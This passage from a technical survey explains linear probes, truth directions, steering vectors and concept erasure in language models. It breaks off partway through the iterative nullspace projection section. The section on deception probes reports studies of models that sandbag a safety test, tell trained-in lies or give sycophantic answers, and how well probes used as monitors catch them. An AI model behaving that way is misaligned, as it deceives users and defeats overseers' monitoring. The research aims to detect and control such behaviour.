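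Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes on the same eight-layer model. The probes reached at most 75% accuracy when the labels were black, white and empty, but 99% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and empty. Nonlinear probes for black, white and empty reached 98.7%, and always guessing the most common colour of each square at that point in the game scored 61.8%.

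The same activations can give both results. A model could store two numbers for a disc along separate directions. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe can read either number. The disc is black when the numbers are equal and white when they differ, so on a graph the black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), are at opposite corners of a square, and the white cases are at the other two. No straight line separates black from white, so a linear probe cannot read the colour, but a nonlinear probe can do so by multiplying the two numbers.

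Telling black discs from white probably contributed little to the score of 75%. A game starts with four discs and adds one per move, so slightly under half of the squares are empty on average. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 73%. Recognizing empty squares is easy, since a linear probe could already tell them from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer.

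"Mine" and "yours" are also the natural labels for the model's task of predicting legal moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are described this way. A similar argument about what the model needs for its task can often guide the choice of probe labels. But anyone whose probe fails can blame the labels and try new ones, so the new labels need support from something other than probe accuracy.

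Nanda and colleagues found this support by editing the activations. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. An older method, which adjusted the activations step by step using a nonlinear probe, left an average of 0.12 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

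So the model both forms these features and uses them, but it can also find legal moves without first working out the whole board. Late in the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, perhaps because nearly every empty square is legal by then. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the study to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

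### True and false statements

Othello is an easier test case because it has exact labels and a tiny world. A harder exercise, now standard, is to test whether a linear probe can detect when a language model is processing a false statement. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers for this in 2023, but Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". A classifier trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may have learned only that "Paris" and "France" are associated.

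Marks and Tegmark built datasets to distinguish these explanations. Each uses a fixed template and simple facts: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", or "x is larger than y". Other sets negate the statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". For the statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.85. In the negated set, it is −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. They also made a set called *likely*, of non-factual text that ends in either a very probable or a less probable token.

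To decide which activations to read, they ran the model on a prompt that asked whether "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true, and saved its activations. They copied these activations, one at a time, into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they copied activations from the city name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They chose to read at the end of the statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, this meant using the activation after layer 15 at the full stop.

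Probes transferred well between topics in the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, although the two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except being true or false. Adding negated statements to the training data improved transfer further. Probes trained on *likely* did worse than chance on some datasets in which probable statements tend to be false. This is good evidence that the truth probes detected something other than how plausible the text sounded. These results don't distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed", because every statement in the main datasets was uncontroversial.

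For the interventions, Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label Spanish translations as true or false. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the activations of an average false statement would give the probe's output for an average true one. They then measured the change in the model's answer as a fraction of the normal gap between true and false statements. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. An edit that raises −0.6 to 0.5 closes 1.1 of the 1.4 gap, an effect of 0.79.

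| Training data | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean-difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean-difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| *Likely* | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
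| *Likely* | Mean-difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, mean-difference directions changed the model's answer far more than logistic ones, even though the probes classified the translations about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how much their directions affect the model's answers. In the 70B model, mean-difference directions had only a small advantage, and among directions trained on the city sets, the logistic ones were slightly better at making the model label true translations as false.

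The bottom row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that these edits change truth. A mean-difference direction computed from probable and improbable text had an effect of 0.70, even though it classified truth badly. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising. They suggest that an edit that makes a statement look plausible to the model might also make the model answer "TRUE", because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations. Repeating the interventions on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a stricter test.

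### Truth probes on new data

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) reused the city sentences and trained logistic probes at every layer of several newer models. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for simple statements was almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, systematically calling true ones false. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. A student who tested only on held-out sentences from the same template would see no difference between layer 5 and layer 16.

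Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require some reasoning, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a claim about how many cities in a list are in Germany. For these statements, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and probes for simple facts transferred less well. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the directions that the probes found.

Probes sometimes transfer surprisingly well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the exam questions. This suggests that clean training data can matter more than a close match in subject.

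Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but they did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other kind, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectations.

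When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the data together, it did well everywhere. So one direction does cover every case, but none of the narrower datasets was enough to find it. The ordinary angle between two probe directions predicted only moderately well whether one probe would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). An adjusted angle, which leaves out directions along which the activations hardly vary, predicted this almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions and still give nearly the same readings.

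### Over a long conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how a probe's readings change when only the preceding text changes. They asked Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied both answers, and trained a logistic probe to distinguish the factual answer from the false one. The probe worked on held-out questions, but its readings reversed when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe might have been detecting only which answer the model was supposed to give.

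Researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify factuality whichever way the model was answering. They then replayed a conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's readings for basic science answers stayed roughly the same, but on questions about chakras it came to rate non-factual answers as factual. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% at the start to zero after the conversation.

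Invented stories on similarly odd subjects had much less effect, which suggests that the change depends on the model taking on a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of the model, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. The readings changed little in the smallest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions.

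One theory of why truth directions form would make this less surprising. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed in a one-layer transformer that such a direction can form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A model that detects whether a text is generally true or false can better predict its next words. If large models learn the feature this way, its direction may partly reflect what is presented as true in the surrounding text, which a long conversation could change.

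### Deception probes

A deception probe uses a model's activations on its own response to predict whether the model is misleading the user. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in scenarios such as a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression did better than the other methods compared, including the mean difference.

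They nevertheless judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence, and the number of false positives supports that judgement when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 999 honest ones, so roughly ten out of eleven flagged responses are honest.

A probe can also score well because of how the test examples are worded. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies followed. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models failed when the style changed, but that training on varied styles raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. Training on varied examples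 is therefore promising when developers can anticipate which kinds of variation matter.

Lies that a model learned to tell in training are harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they believed otherwise. The study found that detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but that every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when training had instilled the lying. One possible reason, raised in a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, is that researchers often train detectors on lies that someone else wrote for the model, so the detectors learn the wrong features.

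### Reading a feature the model may not use

If a probe is accurate on held-out texts and clearly beats a suitable control, it shows that the model forms the concept at the place probed, on that kind of text. It does not show that the model uses the concept. Mueller warns students that probes typically cannot show whether the information affects the model's behaviour.

To get evidence that a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to edit the activations, as they did with the Othello model. A direction that works well for probing doesn't always have the expected effect when used for editing. Ying and colleagues moved activations along the truth directions they had found. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general direction slightly lowered performance, even though it could be used to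 read truth accurately across every dataset. They suggest that the model may encode general truth without relying on it to answer truthfully. However, an unsuccessful edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because editing a different layer or using a different strength might have worked.

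## Steering vectors and contrastive activation addition

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a language model's activations while it runs to change a feature of its output. The edits to the Othello model and to true and false statements worked the same way, but they changed only a predicted move or a one-word answer. Researchers usually use steering to change longer text, such as to make a model more cheerful or less likely to flatter the user.

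### "Love" minus "Hate"

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, found that two short prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. Their first experiments used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,600 numbers per activation. To make its text more loving, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, and save the activations at one layer.
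2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and multiply the result by a coefficient c.
3. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations at the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

If h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer for the text x, the later layers receive

h(prompt) + c · [ h("Love") − h("Hate") ].

The unmodified model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

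Turner and colleagues choose the layer and the coefficient c by trying many combinations. Middle layers work best, and c typically has a magnitude between 3 and 15, so the vector added to the model's activations is several times as large as the difference between the two prompts' activations. The example comes from a single run with random sampling, so it shows what steering can do but not how often it works. In larger tests on film reviews, Turner and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for making models continue negative text positively.

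Another of their vectors is the activation for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus the activation for "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Adding it makes the model bring up weddings, even though both prompts contain the word. If the method only added and subtracted words, the two mentions would roughly cancel.

### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts is as unreliable as a single pair of words, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The conference version lists the first author as Nina Rimsky, so other papers often cite it as Rimsky et al.

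"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" describes experiments that steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of honesty. The dataset for each behaviour has between 290 and 1,000 questions with two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. In one sycophancy question, a user who is a committed Sikh asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with more. In answer A, Sikh teachings are essential for spiritual fulfilment, and in answer B, they are one of several routes to it.

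They ran the model on each question twice, once with each letter at the end, and saved the activations at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ a(qᵢ, pᵢ) − a(qᵢ, nᵢ) ]

Here qᵢ is a question, pᵢ is the letter of the sycophantic answer, nᵢ is the other letter, and a is the activation at the chosen layer.

Both runs use the same question, so the subtraction cancels most of what is specific to it. The answer letters differ, but averaging can remove their effect too. Let s be the part of the difference due to sycophancy and t the part due to having "A" rather than "B". If "A" is the sycophantic answer half the time, then half the differences are s + t and half are s − t, so their average is s.

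It makes sense to look for sycophancy in the activation at a single answer letter because the letter commits the model to a position. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the letter, it typically justified that answer. In the early layers, the activations separated only by letter, but from about a third of the way through the model, they also separated by behaviour.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is an ordinary mean-difference vector. Matching the pairs only ensures that the two groups contain the same questions, which matters less if both groups are large and varied. A comment on an earlier post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation*, cites experiments by Liu and colleagues as evidence that matched pairs are not crucial.

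Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by trying every one with multipliers of −1 and 1. For all seven behaviours, the effect peaked at about layer 13 in the smaller model and at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They used the test questions for this search, which favours the method slightly, but the peak is unlikely to be an accident because the behaviours agree. A vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply from around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then.

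Contrastive activation addition adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, including each token the model generates, whereas Turner and colleagues add theirs only at the beginning of the text. The later method therefore continues to steer the model throughout a long answer.

### The sycophancy results

With a multiplier of 2, the smaller model called eating only dessert for every meal "a great idea", while with −2 it explained that such a diet would be unhealthy.

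Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect by recording the average probability of the sycophantic answer on 50 multiple-choice questions. They also had GPT-4 rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, the model's free-form answers to 50 open-ended questions.

| Test of sycophancy | Multiplier −1 | No steering | Multiplier +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 7B model | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Multiple choice, 13B model | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
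| Open-ended answers, 7B model (0–10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

The open-ended ratings change as expected, although they all stay near the bottom of the scale. In the multiple-choice test, however, adding the sycophancy vector made both models less likely to choose the sycophantic answer. Possibly, adding any large enough vector makes the model less certain, which moves its probabilities towards 0.5. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this. Other behaviours gave clearer results. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, the 13B model's probabilities were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83.

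Panickssery and colleagues also compared steering with finetuning the model on the same questions, that is, training it further on them. Finetuning against sycophancy reduced the 7B model's multiple-choice score from 0.69 to 0.29, far more than steering did. But it left the open-ended rating at 0.58, while steering lowered it to 0.26. This helps explain a dispute in the comments on *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, where one reader argued that finetuning basically eliminates sycophancy and steering adds nothing. The published multiple-choice scores support that claim, but the open-ended ratings don't. Finetuning towards sycophancy is a poor comparison because it reached only 44% accuracy even on the kind of question used for training.

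Sycophancy might also make a model less truthful, since agreeing with a user sometimes means repeating a false belief. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's average probability of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the average to 0.57. But on general exam questions, subtracting the vector lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.58. These effects are small, and they give little reason to think that subtracting a sycophancy vector also makes a model more accurate.

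### What the hypothesis predicts

If a behaviour has one direction that works for every input, adding λ times the steering vector should strengthen the behaviour on every input, and a larger λ should strengthen it more. In the French example, adding λ × (3, 4) raises an activation's dot product with the French direction by 5λ for every phrase.

But the output also depends on how later layers respond to that change. Suppose a neuron in a later layer takes the dot product with the French direction, subtracts 4, and applies a ReLU. With λ = 0.5, every dot product rises by 2.5. The two English phrases go from 0.8 to 3.3 and from 2.0 to 4.5, so the neuron's output stays at 0 for the first and rises by 0.5 for the second. For the French phrase that starts at 5.8, the neuron's output rises by the full 2.5. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with effects of very different sizes. Effects in the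 wrong direction are harder to reconcile with it, because the output of a neuron like this one never falls when the dot product rises.

A smooth response to small multipliers is also weak evidence for the hypothesis. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out that almost any smooth function looks like a straight line over a short enough distance. They argue that the hypothesis also requires the same direction to work throughout the space, so a better test is to apply a vector in contexts other than the one it came from.

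Large multipliers cause a different problem because transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard size before each layer processes it. If the steering vector is very large, little of the original activation remains after rescaling. For example, the English activations (2, 1) and (0, 1) point in clearly different directions, but adding 10 × (3, 4) turns them into (32, 41) and (30, 41). Rescaled to length one, these become (0.62, 0.79) and (0.59, 0.81), so the later layers receive almost the same input for both phrases and can hardly distinguish them.

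Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of multipliers because both GPT-4 and human readers found that larger ones made the text worse. They suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen token positions might allow stronger steering. In practice, the effect can grow with the multiplier only up to a point, and researchers have to find the useful range for each vector by experiment.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

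Average scores can hide large differences between inputs. If steering raises a score by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.6 on the other half, the average rises by 0.2 and the method appears to work.

Tan and colleagues therefore measured the effect on each input separately. They built vectors by contrastive activation addition for 40 datasets covering personality traits, political and religious views, sycophancy, truthfulness and attitudes relevant to AI risk. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21, adding each vector at the last token with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiplier they recorded

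m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. They then fitted a straight line to m as a function of the multiplier and called its slope the steerability. For example, an input with m = −1, 0.5 and 2 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 has a steerability of 1.5. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

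Every dataset contained a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering moved almost half the inputs the wrong way. Some behaviours hardly responded on the typical input. Repeating the layer search for the worst datasets nearly always gave the same best layer, so a bad choice of layer was not the cause.

The answer labels explain part of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the datasets so that the desired answer was A as often as B and, where it applied, "Yes" as often as "No". Some vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was B, and others when it was A. Balancing can cancel the letter's contribution to the vector, but it can't guarantee that the model responds to the vector equally in both cases. Much of the variation in many datasets remained unexplained.

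They also extracted vectors with one prompt and applied them with another, such as one telling the model to believe that humans are watching. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt generally steered well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 meaning identical. Vectors tended to transfer somewhat worse when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

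Steerability in one model also predicted steerability in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. However, each behaviour had only one dataset, so the result cannot separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of the particular questions about it.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a mean difference reliably recovers one direction that strengthens a behaviour in every context. They don't show that the behaviours lack linear representations. Tan and colleagues mention that the datasets may have been too small or too low in quality, or that the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several different ones.

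### Predicting which vectors will work

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Braun (2025) examined whether the activations that produce a steering vector could predict whether it will work. The study used Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, and found two predictors.

The first is how well the pairs' differences agree. In the French example, both differences are (3, 4), so they agree perfectly. Suppose one pair has the difference (4, 1) and the other has (−2, 1), so that their average is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between the average and each difference is 0.86 for the first pair and −0.32 for the second, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding (1, 1) pushes inputs like the second pair slightly away from the behaviour, which could produce the wrong-way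 effects that Tan and colleagues found. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with a higher average cosine.

The other predictor is how well activations with the behaviour separate from those without it along the steering direction. If the two groups overlap heavily, the vector probably does not capture the behaviour well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Because a straight direction may be a poor fit, some researchers steer along curved paths instead.

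Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. For a given behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and their success varied across datasets in similar ways. The type of prompt therefore probably doesn't explain why some datasets are hard to steer.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026), Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this kind of prediction quantitatively. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They calculated each measure on half of the data and tested steering on the other half, using Tan and colleagues' definition of steerability.

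Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean-difference vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the feature. In the French example, ‖μ‖² is 25. Each language's activations are 1 above or below their average in the first entry and don't vary in the second, so both variances are 1 and the SNR is 12.5.

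| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with steerability, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Distance between the groups relative to the spread within them | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Average cosine between the pair differences and the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions still allow a linear separation of the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 |
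| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the pair differences effectively fill | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Across all the models, the correlation between the SNR and steerability was 0.76, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the layer, so the SNR helps predict which datasets will steer well, not just which layers will. This correlation is strong enough to help choose between candidate vectors, but it leaves considerable uncertainty about how well any particular one will steer.

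Part of the correlation may come from vector length. A longer mean-difference vector has a higher SNR, and unless researchers rescale it, it also moves activations further at the same multiplier. Length probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, because mean alignment doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths and predicts steerability almost as well.

To investigate why the SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations by adding up overlapping feature directions, including the target, so that they could check how close the mean difference came to the true direction. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this closeness, −0.33 with the number of other active features, and almost zero with how much the feature directions overlapped. This suggests that steering often fails because the mean difference misses the true direction. But the artificial data always contain a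 true direction, so the experiment can't rule out Braun's explanation that some behaviours don't have one. Both studies also tested only multiple-choice answers, so a high SNR does not guarantee good free-form text.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with simpler ways of controlling a model's text. The benchmark uses 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which are open models from Google. Most of the concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, are narrower than sycophancy or truthfulness.

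Wu and colleagues tested every method on each concept in two ways. The detection test used AUROC to measure how well the method recognized text containing the concept. The steering test measured how well the method made the model bring the concept into its responses to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, adherence to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, and a zero in any category makes the overall score zero.

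One of the methods was the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It finds these directions without labeled data, and another program then describes what each one seems to represent.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
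| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Mean differences were slightly ahead for detection, although their lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. For steering, prompting was clearly the best method. Three kinds of finetuning, which the table omits, came next, with average scores between 0.615 and 0.741. Mean differences scored well below these, and sparse autoencoders scored lower still.

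The linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly, but steering along their weights barely worked. Choosing an autoencoder direction for its accuracy on labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Both results fit the earlier finding that a direction can detect a feature well without being effective for changing it.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored almost as well as the best methods. Many concepts in the texts were probably easy to recognize from vocabulary alone.

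The steering score for mean differences is also an imperfect measure of contrastive activation addition, because the training responses were not closely matched. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained a concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote those without it, in answer to independently chosen instructions. The mean difference therefore includes differences in topic and in the two models' writing styles. Panickssery and colleagues got better results with closely matched pairs. In Llama 2 13B, their steering vectors raised the multiple-choice score more than a system prompt did for four of the seven behaviours, though not for sycophancy. Combining a steering vector with a system prompt often worked best. But their prompts were short and they scored the choice between two letters, so AxBench tests writing more realistically.

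Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of steering. With every method, stronger steering made the responses follow the instructions less well. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then fell. At the later layers, it mostly kept rising while the responses became less useful. A poorly chosen strength is not the main reason for the low scores, because they had already chosen the best strength for each method and concept, although they used the same strength for every input.

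### Adapting the strength to the context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, argue that a fixed strength is too much for some inputs and too little for others. Their method keeps a fixed direction d at each layer but calculates the coefficient from the current activation h:

h + (c · h + b) d

The vector c and the constant b determine how much steering each activation gets. If c is zero, the method is ordinary steering with strength b.

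In the French example, let d be (0.6, 0.8), c be (−0.6, −0.8) and b be 7. The coefficient is then 7 minus the activation's dot product with the French direction. The English activation (2, 1) has a dot product of 2, so it gets a coefficient of 5 and moves to (5, 5), its French translation. The French activation (5, 5) already has a dot product of 7, so it gets a coefficient of zero and does not move. A fixed coefficient of 5 would move it to (8, 9), well beyond any of the French examples.

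Hsu and colleagues take d from a probe or a mean difference, using up to 200 labelled prompts. They then freeze the model and train c and b on only ten prompts paired with desired completions, to make those completions more probable. They test the method on 11 tasks, including positive sentiment, truthful answers and step-by-step reasoning, in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

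It did better than fixed-strength steering on nearly every combination of model and task. Its average was higher whether the direction came from a mean difference, logistic regression or a third kind of probe. It also matched or beat two common finetuning methods trained on the same ten completions. Another method that adapts the strength, but scales it by a single number found by trial and error, did no better than a fixed strength on average, so how a method learns the adjustment seems to matter.

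Changing the coefficient within a text lets the method steer different parts in different directions, whereas a fixed coefficient can push the whole text in only one. In one test, the model filled in a structured record, and the method made the sentiment of one field more positive and that of another more negative while leaving a third intact. A coefficient that can change sign might also help with inputs that ordinary steering moves the wrong way, but testing this would require measuring the effect on individual inputs, as Tan and colleagues did. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with fixed-strength steering and finetuning but not with prompting, so their results do not overturn the AxBench ranking.

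The improvement also makes it harder to tell how much the direction itself contributes. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, c and b together contain about 131,000 trained numbers. On several tasks, Hsu and colleagues could steer a model even when they replaced d with a random direction or a single neuron at each layer. Directions from probes generally worked better, so the choice of direction still matters. But when the strength is trained, successful steering does not by itself show that the direction represents the concept. An experiment also needs random directions with equally well-trained strengths as a control.

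## Concept erasure: removing what a linear reader can use

Concept erasure means editing activations so that a chosen class of readers, such as all linear probes, can no longer recover a feature from them. People use it for fairness, for example to stop a hiring tool from using gender, and for interpretability, to find out whether a model needs a feature. In the French example, projecting out the mean-difference vector made each phrase identical to its translation. The best-known early attempt on real data, which targeted gender in word vectors, removed much less of the feature.

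### The gender direction

Word2vec vectors trained on Google News complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove such stereotypes and keep legitimate differences, such as the one between "queen" and "king". They took ten differences such as she − he and mother − father, and found the single direction g that accounted for most of the variation among them. For every word that should be neutral, they replaced the vector w with

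w − (w · g) g

and rescaled the result to length one. They also adjusted the gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally far from both members. After this, "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

To test the result, they had a program generate 150 analogies to she–he and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and in 6% after it. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%. Northeastern's reading list includes this work as an early template for manipulating concept directions but leaves out the critique that followed.

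Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the old bias could still be recovered from the same edited vectors. They labelled each neutral word as male or female according to its dot product with he − she before the edit. Then they sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the labels of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

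An invented example shows how this can happen. The first entry of each vector is the gender direction, and the second is a topic, positive for caring work and negative for command. "Nurse" is (2, 3), "nanny" is (1, 4), "captain" is (−1, −4) and "boss" is (−2, −3). Deleting the first entry leaves 3, 4, −4 and −3, and the sign of the remaining entry still predicts the original label. "Nurse" is still near "nanny", even though it is no longer near "she".

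The clustering result is more damaging than the classifier's, although its method is cruder. Assigning each point to the nearer of two centres separates the groups with a flat boundary, so even a linear reader could recover most of the labels. However, some of what survived is meaning worth keeping. For example, the most female-biased words included "breastfeeding", which belongs near other words about motherhood. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed the problem, which they called indirect bias, and cautioned that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both male-biased but resemble each other for other reasons.

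### Iterative nullspace projection

The direction she − he comes from a few hand-picked words, so an obvious improvement is to learn the direction from labelled data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed doing this repeatedly, in a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
2. Project its weight vector w out of every activation, so that w · a = 0 for all of them.
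3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

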